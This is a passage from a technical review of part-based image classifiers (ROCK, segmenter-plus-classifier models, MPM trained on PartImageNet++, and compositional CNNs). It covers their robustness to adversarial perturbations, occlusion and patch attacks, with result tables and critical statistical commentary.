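| Full ROCK | 28.2% | 8.6% | 10.7% |

ROCK leads by 22.8 points at 1/255 on Pascal-Part-C. Segmenting whole objects, without dividing them into parts, accounts for 9.0 of those points, or about two fifths. Dividing the objects into parts adds 5.0 points, the linkage rules add 8.1, and weighting the rules adds 0.7. At 2/255, part labels without the rules did not help.

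On PartImageNet-C, which has 125 classes, the total lead is only 5.3 points, and 1.9 of those come from the rules. The rules may help less on this dataset because Li and colleagues wrote them for broad groups. Every kind of bird has the same links, so a missing link can't help ROCK tell one kind of bird from another.

The gain from the rules is also the least certain, because the rules make ROCK hard to attack with gradients. The versions without rules just add up probabilities, so PGD can use their gradients directly. Some of the increase from 19.4% to 27.5% could therefore come from a weaker attack rather than a stronger network.

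Attacks that don't need gradients provide a partial check. SPSA estimates the gradient by trying random changes to the picture, while RayS searches for a wrong answer using only the network's output labels. With epsilon at 4/255 on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK led the matched baseline by 26 points under SPSA (60.5% against 34.7%) but by only 10 under RayS (22.5% against 12.2%), so its lead evidently depends a good deal on the attack. However, ROCK doesn't show the typical sign of gradient masking, which is that attacks without gradients succeed more often than white-box ones. At 2/255, its accuracy was 46.1% under RayS and 8.6% under the adaptive attacks.

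Li and colleagues also combined ROCK with adversarial training. Their strongest method builds on TRADES, a variant that penalizes a network for giving different outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. The method also disturbs the network's connection strengths during training and averages them over time. The table shows accuracy on PartImageNet-C under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Plain adversarial training with PGD | Strongest recipe |
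|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Matched baseline | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| ROCK | 11.8% | 17.3% |

ROCK beats ResNet-50 by 5.8 points with the strongest training recipe. ResNeXt-101, which has about four times as many parameters as ROCK, trails ROCK by 3.1 points. With plain adversarial training, ROCK leads by only 1.3 points. The test set has about 2,050 pictures, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

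### A segmenter with a tiny classifier

Sitawarin and colleagues avoided hard steps. Their segmenter produces a mask for each part that gives the part's probability at every pixel. A tiny classifier then predicts the object's class from the masks alone. The complete model has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50.

The paper focuses on two versions of the classifier. The grid version averages each mask within the squares of a coarse 4-by-4 grid and passes the averages to a few small layers. The box version summarizes each part in five numbers: a confidence score, the horizontal and vertical position of its center, and its width and height.

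An ordinary bounding box would jump whenever the outermost pixel of a part changed, and PGD can't follow jumps. The box version therefore uses averages. If $p_i(h)$ is the share of part $i$'s total probability that lies in row $h$, its vertical center and height are

$$c_i = \sum_h p_i(h)\,h, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\sum_h p_i(h)\,(h - c_i)^2}.$$

If a quarter of a wing lies in row 4, half in row 5 and a quarter in row 6, its center is at row 5 and its height is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.7. The same formulas applied to columns give the horizontal center and the width.

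The segmenter and the classifier train together on a joint loss,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{seg}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalizes wrong answers, $L_{\text{seg}}$ penalizes wrongly labeled pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In adversarial training, the attack tries to raise only $L_{\text{class}}$, but the model then has to get both the class and the mask right on the attacked picture.

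Ordinary attacks work on this design because every step is smooth, and the results seem consistent with an absence of gradient masking. Raising epsilon to 32/255 brought accuracy below 2%. RayS was much weaker than AutoAttack on one of the models, where accuracy was 71.0% under RayS and 39.4% under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried fooling the segmenter first and then using that result as the starting point for an attack on the whole model, but AutoAttack was stronger in every case.

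### Two comparisons with different results

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the models on three datasets. Part-ImageNet has 24,095 pictures in 11 broad classes such as "quadruped" and "reptile". Cityscapes has crops of street scenes that show either a human or a vehicle. PASCAL-Part has 3,662 pictures in five classes. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

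| Training and model | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD, grid version | 85.6% / 39.4% | 94.8% / 70.2% | 49.6% / 38.5% |
| PGD, box version | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES, grid version | 90.9% / 19.8% | 97.1% / 62.5% | 83.1% / 29.9% |
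| TRADES, box version | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

With PGD training, the part-based models gained only 0.7 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy over ResNet-50, but their clean accuracy was 2.5 to 15.3 points higher. With TRADES, the researchers picked part-based models whose clean accuracy was similar to or slightly higher than ResNet-50's, and their robust accuracy was 10 to 17 points higher. Either comparison could mislead if quoted alone, because the first shows a small gain in robustness and the second a large one.

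Both results hold because making a network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, and TRADES has a setting that controls this tradeoff. Each kind of network can therefore reach a range of combinations of robustness and clean accuracy. The next table compares ResNet-50 and the box version at nearly equal clean accuracy, using the researchers' trials with different settings on Part-ImageNet.

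| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, box version |
|---|---|---|
| About 91% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| About 88% | 22.9% | 35.3% |
| About 85.5% | 27.1% | 39.0% |

ResNet-50 loses robustness quickly as its clean accuracy approaches 91%, so the gap is widest there. Lowering its clean accuracy by one point, from 90.6% to 89.6%, would have raised its robust accuracy from 7.7% to 13.0%. The part-based design hardly raised the highest robust accuracy in these trials, which was 37.7% for ResNet-50 and 39.5% for the box version. Its main benefit is that the model keeps far more of its clean accuracy as it becomes more robust.

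The part-based models still needed adversarial training to resist attacks. Without it, both reached about 95% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet but 0% under AutoAttack, the same robust accuracy as ResNet-50. Both part-based models were more robust than ResNet-50 to ordinary disturbances. For example, when the researchers put objects in front of backgrounds from other classes, both scored 65.1%, compared with 58.6% for ResNet-50.

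### What kind of label is needed

The part-based models differ from ResNet-50 in both their design and the information they receive in training. Sitawarin and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by changing the labels. The results below are for Part-ImageNet with PGD training.

| Model and extra labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 74.7% | 37.7% |
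| Part-based design, none | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part-based design, center of each part | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Part-based design, outline of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part-based design, box around each part | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Part-based design, outline of each part | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The small gain in robust accuracy appears even without part labels, so it must come from the design. The labels instead raise clean accuracy, by 8.7 points with part outlines and 6.6 with outlines of whole objects. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that part labels are still important, but the 2.1-point difference is about as large as the effect of tuning. When they weighted the two losses equally, clean accuracy was 83.9% with part outlines and 82.8% with object outlines.

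On PASCAL-Part, replacing part outlines with boxes, which are cheaper to label, lowered clean accuracy from 77.3% to 66.2%. The researchers ran these controls only with PGD training, so it is unknown how much of the 10 to 17 point gain under TRADES would remain with object outlines alone.

Other variants show that the arrangement of the parts mattered little. One averages each mask over the whole picture, which discards the position of every part, and it did exactly as well as the 4 by 4 grid when the loss weights were equal (83.9% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy). Another is a vote among pixels, which adds up the scores of all the parts of a class at each pixel and averages the sums over the picture. It reached 84.5% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy.

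In a two-headed version of the model, the segmenter and the classifier share most of a network, but the classifier never receives the masks. Its best results were about 86% clean accuracy and 39% robust accuracy, about the same as the grid version. Learning to segment seems to improve the network's internal features, and the classifier benefits whether or not it uses an explicit list of parts.

These controls suggest that the benefit comes mostly from richer training labels, and only slightly from recognizing objects by their parts. *Feature Averaging* (2024), which studies why ordinary training produces fragile networks, supports this reading. Its theory and experiments indicate that finer-grained labels make classification more robust, and it interprets the results of Sitawarin and colleagues as an example of this effect.

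ROCK may be a partial exception, since its linkage rules seemed to add robustness on Pascal-Part-C.

### Few classes and expensive labels

Both designs have been tested only on small problems. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the datasets small and "part-friendly", even though their team includes two of ROCK's developers. They add that ROCK's hard step may have led to an overestimate of its robustness. They then built MPM, a model trained with part labels on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

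The researchers chose or adapted their datasets to suit part-based models. Li and colleagues dropped classes whose part labels didn't suit segmentation, such as cars labeled only with body, tires and side mirrors. ROCK can't handle an object with no obvious parts, such as a basketball. Sitawarin and colleagues merged 158 kinds of animals and objects into 11 classes, so their model never had to tell one breed of dog from another, a task in which locating the head may not help much.

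The need for labels is a less serious problem, because both teams managed with far fewer. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a segmenter on 10% of the labeled pictures and used it to label the rest. A new model trained on the combined human and machine labels reached 84.9% clean and 39.8% robust accuracy, almost the same as with a full set of human labels.

Li and colleagues also tried a method that divides objects into regions without human part labels. It failed on many classes, sometimes marking regions outside the object, so they kept only the 45 classes whose regions looked reasonable. On these classes, with epsilon at 1/255, ROCK reached 19.6% accuracy with the automatic regions and 22.6% with human labels, compared with 7.3% for the matched baseline. Clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.0%.

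The automatic regions didn't clearly correspond to parts like "head" or "leg", and Li and colleagues derived the linkage rules by counting which regions usually touched. Most of ROCK's advantage therefore doesn't depend on using parts that people would name.

### How fragile the segmenters are

Both designs depend on their segmenters, and segmenters are easy to fool. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a comparison of 76 segmentation models, attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely.

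Adversarial training protects segmentation models less than researchers had thought. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested 22 adversarially trained models with ten attacks at 8/255 and counted only the most successful attack on each picture. None of the models trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures kept more than about 0.5% of pixels correct, even though some were published models with a reputation for robustness.

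Models trained only on attacked pictures did better, but part of the gain came from background pixels. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, several of these models labelled 39% to 48% of all pixels correctly under attack, but only 8% to 9% of object pixels. The best model labelled 70.6% of all pixels and 55.5% of object pixels correctly. Even with that model's design, attacks often erased small objects completely from the output while large ones remained. This could be a particular problem for part-based classifiers, because parts are smaller than the objects they belong to.

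The study also gives a reason to doubt some of the attacks on ROCK. Four of the five are modified versions of an older attack, DAG, which pushes pixels toward wrong labels. When Halmosi and colleagues ran the original DAG on models trained only on attacked street scenes, it did no measurable damage, but their full set of attacks cut the same models' average overlap with the true regions from about 33% to between 16% and 22%.

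Li and colleagues had changed DAG to make it stronger, so the comparison isn't exact, but their results show a similar pattern. Against adversarially trained ROCK on Pascal-Part-C at 8/255, the four DAG attacks left between 42.7% and 47.6% accuracy, while the fifth, which follows the scoring formula, left 32.6%. The DAG attacks were weaker partly because ROCK's adversarial training used one of them. AutoAttack, using the gradient from the strongest of the five, lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 31.7%. ROCK's reported robustness therefore depends heavily on one way of getting around the hard step. Halmosi and colleagues didn't test ROCK, so it is unclear how far their attacks would lower the figure.

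This objection applies less to the results of Sitawarin and colleagues. They attacked the whole model and counted misclassifications, so their robust accuracy already reflects any mask errors that change the predicted class. They also trained the segmenter on attacked images. In a separate test where they used PGD to attack the segmenter, more than 60% of its labeling stayed correct with adversarial training, compared with less than 10% without it. Stronger attacks would probably lower the 60% figure, but that would mainly affect how much people can trust the masks.

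### What a person sees in the masks

The masks are the most obvious aid to understanding, since they show which regions the model took for which parts. The two models' masks look quite different under attack. In examples from Li and colleagues, a ROCK model without adversarial training still classified pictures correctly after an attack at 1/255. The attack had badly disturbed the regions, but some of the links between them had survived.

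In the adversarially trained models of Sitawarin and colleagues, the parts mostly keep their shapes under attacks at 8/255. Most of the models label more than 80% of pixels correctly on clean pictures and about 70% on attacked ones. When an attack succeeds, most of the object's pixels get the wrong label, but the parts keep their outlines and remain separate from the background. For example, a dog's head might still appear as a head-shaped region but be labeled "reptile head".

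Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that these stable shapes explain the improved robustness. In tests that set shape against texture, both their models and ROCK relied more on shape than ordinary networks did. But the shapes also stay stable when an attack succeeds, so they can't be enough to prevent misclassification. The variants that ignore position were almost as robust, which suggests that the models hardly use the layout of the parts. Neither team built a model whose part labels left out the class, such as "head" instead of "reptile head". Such a model would have to rely on shape and arrangement, as Biederman proposed that people do.

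For the same reason, the masks are a poor way to detect attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues describe an earlier defense that flags a picture if its parts don't fit the predicted class. Its inventors didn't test it against an adaptive attack. If an attack relabels the parts to match the wrong class, as happened here, this check won't flag the picture. A person who compares the mask with the photograph will notice that the dog's head is labeled as a reptile's, but they could have seen the mistake just as well from the predicted class, "reptile".

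Neither team tested whether the masks help people predict a model's answers. They probably would, since the masks are the tiny classifier's only input and are usually wrong when the answer is wrong. But that would be weak evidence that the model is easy to understand, because a region labeled "reptile head" already reveals the answer. The masks are more useful for locating a mistake because, unlike a class label alone, they can show that a model confused the animal with its background, or that it found the whole animal and misnamed it.

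## Part labels for all of ImageNet

ROCK handles at most 125 classes, and Sitawarin and colleagues' models at most 11. ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training pictures, but the largest earlier set of part labels covered only 158 of its classes. Li and colleagues made PartImageNet++, which has part outlines for 100 pictures of every class. They used it to train a classifier called MPM (Multi-scale Part-supervised recognition Model) and compared it with the same network trained without part labels.

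### Deciding what counts as a part

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the outlines. The finished dataset has 100,000 pictures, about 3,300 kinds of part and 406,364 masks, each marking one part in one picture. For 90 classes, the team reused outlines from the earlier dataset.

Deciding which parts to label was harder than specifying the outlines. The team first looked up each class in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, which lists a handle, a striker and a hammerhead as the parts of a hammer. When Wikidata didn't make the parts clear, they asked volunteers which ones mattered for recognizing the object. The volunteers thought head, body, foot and tail were enough for most four-legged animals, but that a ram also needed horns.

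The labeled parts had to cover the whole object, and the team aimed for three to eight kinds of part per class. This target led to some rather artificial divisions. For example, a maraca has only a head and a stick, so the team split the stick into a joint and a handle. If two parts overlapped heavily, annotators outlined only the larger one. On a guitar, they outlined the fingerboard but not the strings.

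Some objects have no obvious parts. For a flatworm, the annotators outlined the whole animal and counted it as a single part, so the "part label" adds nothing except the animal's position and shape. Even where a class has several parts, a picture may show few of them. Li and colleagues report that 46% of the pictures have only one or two masks. (The total number of masks implies an average of four per picture, which is more than their breakdown allows, so the breakdown may count kinds of part instead of separate regions.)

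As in ROCK, each part label belongs to a single class, so classes can't share these parts as they could share Biederman's geons.

### A network that learns parts and then drops them

The pictures with part labels make up less than 8% of ImageNet's training set. To label the rest, Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on PartImageNet++ and used its guesses as labels, called pseudo-labels. Every training picture already has a class label, so they could filter out parts that don't belong to that class, such as a radio's button in a picture of a cat. On held-out pictures, this filter raised the segmenter's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining the right parts, from 37.2 to 40.7.

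MPM is a ResNet-50 with small branches attached during training. A ResNet-50 processes a picture in stages $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_l$, most of which describe it on a coarser grid than the stage before. A branch $g_i$ predicts the part at each cell of the grid from the features at stage $i$:

$$\hat{M}_i = g_i(f_i(\cdots f_1(x))).$$

The branches use the last three grids, which have 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. Small parts disappear on the coarsest grid. The finer grids can show them, but the features there are too simple to identify a part reliably, so MPM also passes information down from the coarser grids to the finer ones. The training loss is

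$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\left(L_{28} + L_{14} + L_{7}\right),$$

where the last three terms penalize wrong part labels on each grid, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. Adversarial training works much as it did for Sitawarin and colleagues, but with epsilon at 4/255.

The branches are deliberately small, with about 4.5 million parameters in total. A large branch could identify the parts by itself, and training would then do little to make the main network represent them.

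After training, Li and colleagues remove the branches, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters. Its robustness figures are easier to trust than ROCK's because it has no hard step that could distort the gradients an attack relies on. But anyone inspecting the deployed network sees no parts. A user could keep the branches and display their maps, but the classifier doesn't use those maps. MPM is therefore a conventional classifier rather than a part-based one, and it tests whether learning about parts improves such a classifier, as the two-headed model of Sitawarin and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

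### A gain of about one point

Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 10,000 test pictures, ten from each class. Besides attacks that limited the change to each pixel, they ran attacks that limited the sum of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ limit, set at 75) or the square root of the summed squared changes (the $\ell_2$ limit, set at 2). Neither network had trained against attacks with either of these last two limits.

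| Test | Same network without parts | MPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.7 |
| Epsilon at 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% | 1.0 |
| Epsilon at 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% | 1.0 |
| $\ell_1$ limit | 5.0% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| $\ell_2$ limit | 21.6% | 24.3% | 2.7 |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

With 10,000 pictures, each figure at 4/255 has a margin of error of about one point. Testing both networks on the same pictures makes the difference between them more precise. MPM was ahead on every test, so the choice of pictures probably doesn't explain its lead. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the results give one figure per network without the spread over repeated training runs. A similar result in a second experiment makes luck somewhat less likely. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a different network, ResNeXt-50, part labels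 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 48.0% to 48.9%.

The gain extends to ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and fog, where the average accuracy of the adversarially trained networks rose from 34.9% to 36.4%.

The better training recipe improved robustness more than the parts did. The best earlier ResNet-50 in the comparison averaged 17.1% over the four attacks, and the new baseline, trained without parts, averaged 19.3%. The recipe therefore added 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 from the parts.

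MPM also beat the older part-based models on their own classes. At 4/255, for instance, it scored 42.3% on ROCK's 125 classes, compared with ROCK's 34.2%. Li and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison, because the models were trained on different data.

Part labels affected clean accuracy much less here than in the work of Sitawarin and colleagues, where they added 8.7 points on 11 broad classes. This is probably because ImageNet's own labels are already detailed. A network can learn to recognize a broad class like "reptile" without learning most of what distinguishes one reptile from another, so a label like "reptile head" gives it a good deal of extra guidance. Part labels help less when the network is already learning to separate 1,000 classes from over a million examples.

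### Versions that did worse than no parts

The one-point gain depends heavily on how the part labels enter training. The next table shows the alternatives that Li and colleagues tried.

| Version | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parts | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Full MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Pseudo-labels without the class filter | 67.8% | 38.8% | 13.1% |
| Human labels only, no pseudo-labels | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
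| Coarsest grid only | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Two coarsest grids | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| Three grids, nothing passed down | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
| Outlines of whole objects | 67.5% | 37.3% | – |
| Two-stage model | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |

Five of the seven alternatives were less robust at 4/255 than the network without parts. The worst used only the human labels, the most accurate ones, and lost five points. Li and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the small set of labeled pictures. Part labels alone clearly don't make a network more robust. When small design changes move the score by two points, the best of several designs will tend to look a little better than it is, especially if its developers compared the designs on the test pictures.

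The two-stage model, which follows the design of Sitawarin and colleagues, matters most for the argument about parts because it is the only one in the table that predicts the class from a map of the parts. It needs 60.9 million parameters, more than twice as many as MPM, because it has to distinguish about 3,300 kinds of part. Its lead over the network without parts is 0.6 points at 4/255, which is too small to be confident about. So at this scale, there is no good evidence that explicit parts make a classifier more robust.

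Sitawarin and colleagues had found whole-object outlines nearly as useful as part outlines, but here object outlines did 1.8 points worse at 4/255, and Li and colleagues conclude that the finer labels are critical. The difference is smaller over a wider range of attacks. The average result for 4/255 and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits is 21.6% without outlines, 22.3% with object outlines and 23.2% with part outlines. By that measure, nearly half of the gain comes from showing the network where the object is, much as it did for ROCK.

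### Learning new classes from a few pictures

Li and colleagues also tested whether parts help a network learn classes that were absent from its training. In the hardest version, the network gets one labeled picture from each of five new classes and must sort other pictures into those classes. DeepEMD, an existing method that compares regions of different pictures, improved from 62.8% to 64.0% accuracy when it used the annotated parts as its regions. Another method, Meta-Baseline, improved from 73.8% to 74.7% when the team added three branches, each processing one of the picture's three largest parts. With five labeled pictures per class, the gains were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

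In these experiments, the annotations give the part locations, so the network doesn't have to find them. The experiments also don't test systematic generalization, since the classes themselves are new.

Li and colleagues suggest that the Meta-Baseline version is easier to interpret, because each branch has a weight that shows how much it contributes. That seems optimistic, because the weights are fixed after training and the branches receive parts chosen by size. The same branch might process a cat's body in one picture and a car's door in another, so a user can't tell from its weight which part mattered in a particular picture.

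### Agreement with human mistakes

If part labels made a network see more as people do, it should also make more of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this with distorted pictures that people had already classified in an earlier study. They measured error consistency, which is how often a network and a person are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the person is right with probability $p_h$ and the network with probability $p_m$, then the agreement expected by chance is

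$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Suppose a person gets 80% of the pictures right and a network gets 70%. By chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 62% of the pictures. If they actually match on 70%, error consistency is $0.08/0.38$, or about 0.21. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

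| Training | Without parts | With parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Adversarial | 0.252 | 0.261 |

Parts raised the score by 0.009 with either kind of training, while adversarial training raised it by 0.057, over six times as much. Li and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that human vision relies on a hierarchy of parts, but an increase this small is weak evidence, particularly since MPM doesn't use parts when it classifies a picture.

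Making a robust network even more robust may not make its choices more like people's. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained ImageNet models on their pictures, which they had designed to make other models disagree. On average, the models matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, agreement with people was not significantly related to size, clean accuracy or robustness.

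### What larger models and more data bring

Researchers commonly compare defended networks on the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues). None of the leading ImageNet entries depends on part labels, and their robust accuracy is far higher than MPM's. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 and includes two published results missing from the leaderboard's table.

| Network | Robust accuracy |
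|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without parts | 38.1% |
| MPM | 39.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T with a modified first stage | 49.5% |
| Swin-L, top of the leaderboard's table | 59.7% |
| ViT-g trained on web-scale data | 71.0% |
| Larger models trained with synthetic pictures | 71.5% |

Small differences between these rows mean little because the test pictures vary, but differences of 10 or 30 points are meaningful. An older ResNet-50 scores 35.0% on RobustBench and 35.9% on the pictures that Li and colleagues chose, a difference about as large as the gain from parts. Li and colleagues avoided RobustBench's 5,000 pictures because three classes had no picture among them. Another Swin-L scores 59.6% on RobustBench and 62.3% on the smaller sample that Reznik and colleagues cite.

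ConvNeXt-T is the most informative comparison, because it scores 10 points higher than MPM with only about 12% more parameters (28.6 million). The model comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which found that minor changes to a network's design and training had a large effect on its robustness. The most important design change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the picture into separate patches, with a short series of convolutional layers.

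Larger models and more training data add more robustness. Swin-L has nearly eight times as many parameters as MPM. The ViT-g result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trained a giant transformer on pictures collected from the web. The model's clean accuracy is 83.9%, higher than the 76.5% that RobustBench lists for an undefended ResNet-50. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised robust accuracy slightly further with computer-generated training pictures and larger models. The leaderboard lags behind this work, as its newest model dated from 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026.

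Training a giant model takes far more compute than training a ResNet-50, whereas MPM's part labels add no compute when the network runs. That could make parts attractive to someone limited to a small model, but ConvNeXt-T offers ten times the gain at almost the same size. The two approaches could be combined, since MPM's branches could be attached to most networks that work in stages. Li and colleagues report its classification results only for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, so it is unknown whether part labels would help a ConvNeXt or Swin that is already much more robust.

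## Networks built from local evidence, tested with occlusion and patches

Part labels improved MPM's robustness by only about one point against attackers who could change every pixel. Parts should help more against adversarial patch attacks, in which the attacker can change the pixels inside a small patch as much as they like but can't change the rest of the picture. This is because most part detectors then keep working, as in the example of five detectors and a vote. Such attacks are also practical, since someone can print a patterned sticker and put it on a road sign.

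A patch also hides whatever is behind it, so it is an extreme case of occlusion, in which one object partly blocks the view of another. The part-based networks with the best results against patches were originally designed to handle ordinary occlusion.

### Explaining away what blocks the view

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from VGG-16, an older conventional network that turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors before classifying it. They replaced its final stage with a model that has three components:

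- A dictionary of part-like features comes from grouping similar feature vectors in the training pictures. Image patches that match the same entry tend to look alike and often show the same kind of thing. Nobody labels the parts.
- A spatial model for each class gives the probability of finding each entry at each position, such as where a car's tires should be. Each class has four of these layouts, which roughly correspond to different viewpoints.
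- Five occluder models describe how often each entry appears in pictures without any of the objects, regardless of position.

The design therefore combines both theories of human recognition, since it stores arrangements of parts but keeps separate ones for different views.

At each position, the network uses either the object layout or an occluder model, whichever fits better. Leaving out a fixed weight for how common occlusion is, the score of a layout is

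$$S = \sum_p \max\left(\log P_{\text{object}}(f_p),\ \log P_{\text{occluder}}(f_p)\right),$$

where $f_p$ is the feature vector at position $p$. The layout with the highest score determines the class.

In a made-up example with three positions, a patch covers the third position of a car. The car layout has log probabilities of −1, −1 and −9, and the bus layout has −3, −3 and −2. Without an occluder model, the totals are −11 for the car and −8 for the bus, so the network classifies the image as a bus. If an occluder model gives −4 at every position, that −4 replaces the car's −9, and the car wins by −6 to −8. This is called explaining away, because the network attributes the mismatch to something in front of the car. The protection is limited, because a patch that matched the bus layout perfectly, with a log probability of 0, would raise the bus total to −6 and produce a tie.

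Kortylewski and colleagues tested the network on images of vehicles that they had covered with white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects. They also used photographs in which real objects blocked the view. The table shows accuracy by how much of the vehicle was hidden. The results for artificial occlusion are averages over the four kinds.

| Pictures and network | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
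|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial occlusion, VGG-16 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.9% |
| Artificial occlusion, compositional | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 89.4% |
| Real occlusion, VGG-16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| Real occlusion, compositional | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Real occlusion, VGG-16 trained with pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Real occlusion, compositional, trained with pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

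In the first four rows, the networks trained only on unobstructed vehicles. The compositional network scored 26 points higher under the heaviest artificial occlusion and 23 points higher under the heaviest real occlusion, and it was no less accurate on unobstructed vehicles.

Much of this advantage disappeared when both networks trained on pictures with occluders pasted in. With 40–60% of the vehicle hidden, the compositional network's lead over VGG-16 on real photographs fell from 12 points to 2. At the heaviest level of occlusion it fell to 10 points, but that level has only 73 pictures, so 10 points is seven pictures. Kortylewski and colleagues emphasize that VGG-16 with this training still did worse than the compositional network without it.

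The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from the parts and how much from ignoring the occluded region. TDAPNet, an earlier network that uses attention to suppress occluded features, averaged 83.2% under the heaviest artificial occlusion, closing most of the gap between VGG-16 and the compositional network. It scored only 69.9% on real photographs with the same amount of occlusion.

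VGG-16 is also a weak baseline by current standards. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. Transformer and convolutional versions were about equally accurate on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did much better when occluders were scattered across the picture. Training methods mattered too. A current transformer might therefore match a compositional network without any dictionary of parts.

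The compositional network can also map where it detects an occluder, although it was trained only on class labels. The maps were most accurate when the occluders were white boxes or noise, and less accurate when they were textures or natural objects. Kortylewski and colleagues measured accuracy only on pictures the network classified correctly, so the results don't show how reliable the maps are when the network is wrong.

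### Patches placed by an attacker

Unlike an ordinary occluder, an adversarial patch has a position and pattern chosen by an attacker. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested compositional networks with two black-box patch attacks. Texture PatchAttack learns by trial and error which texture to take from a prepared collection and where to put it. Sparse-RS randomly changes the patch's position and pixels to find a combination that fools the network. The patches covered 10% of each vehicle image and 1% of each traffic sign image.

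Cosgrove and colleagues report the share of initially correct answers that each attack overturned. This measure can make a network look robust even if it classifies few images correctly without an attack. The table therefore gives robust accuracy, calculated from their figures as clean accuracy times the share of correct answers that survived a single patch.

| Network | Vehicles: clean | Texture PatchAttack | Sparse-RS | Signs: clean | Texture PatchAttack | Sparse-RS |
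|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 95.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16 with adversarial training | 96.0% | 63.2% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Compositional | 98.2% | 90.5% | 80.5% | 61.7% | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| Compositional, fine-tuned and combined with VGG-16 | – | – | – | 93.0% | 33.1% | 22.5% |

On images of vehicles, the compositional network was far more robust to patch attacks than VGG-16, even though it had never been trained on patches. Its layouts of how parts are arranged seem to have helped. In one example, the attack pasted wheels onto the picture, and the network treated them as occluders, presumably because its layouts make wheels unlikely in those places.

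Traffic signs were a weak point for the compositional network because many of its dictionary entries were generic features that fitted several speed limit signs, which differ only in their digits. Cosgrove and colleagues fine-tuned the features so that a single position could predict the class. Some entries then matched a particular sign, such as "30" or "70", and clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 75.9%. To raise it further, they kept VGG-16's prediction unless it was less than 95% confident, and used the compositional network for the rest. This brought clean accuracy to 93.0% but reduced the lead over adversarial training under Sparse-RS to about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance on a test set of 1,000 pictures.

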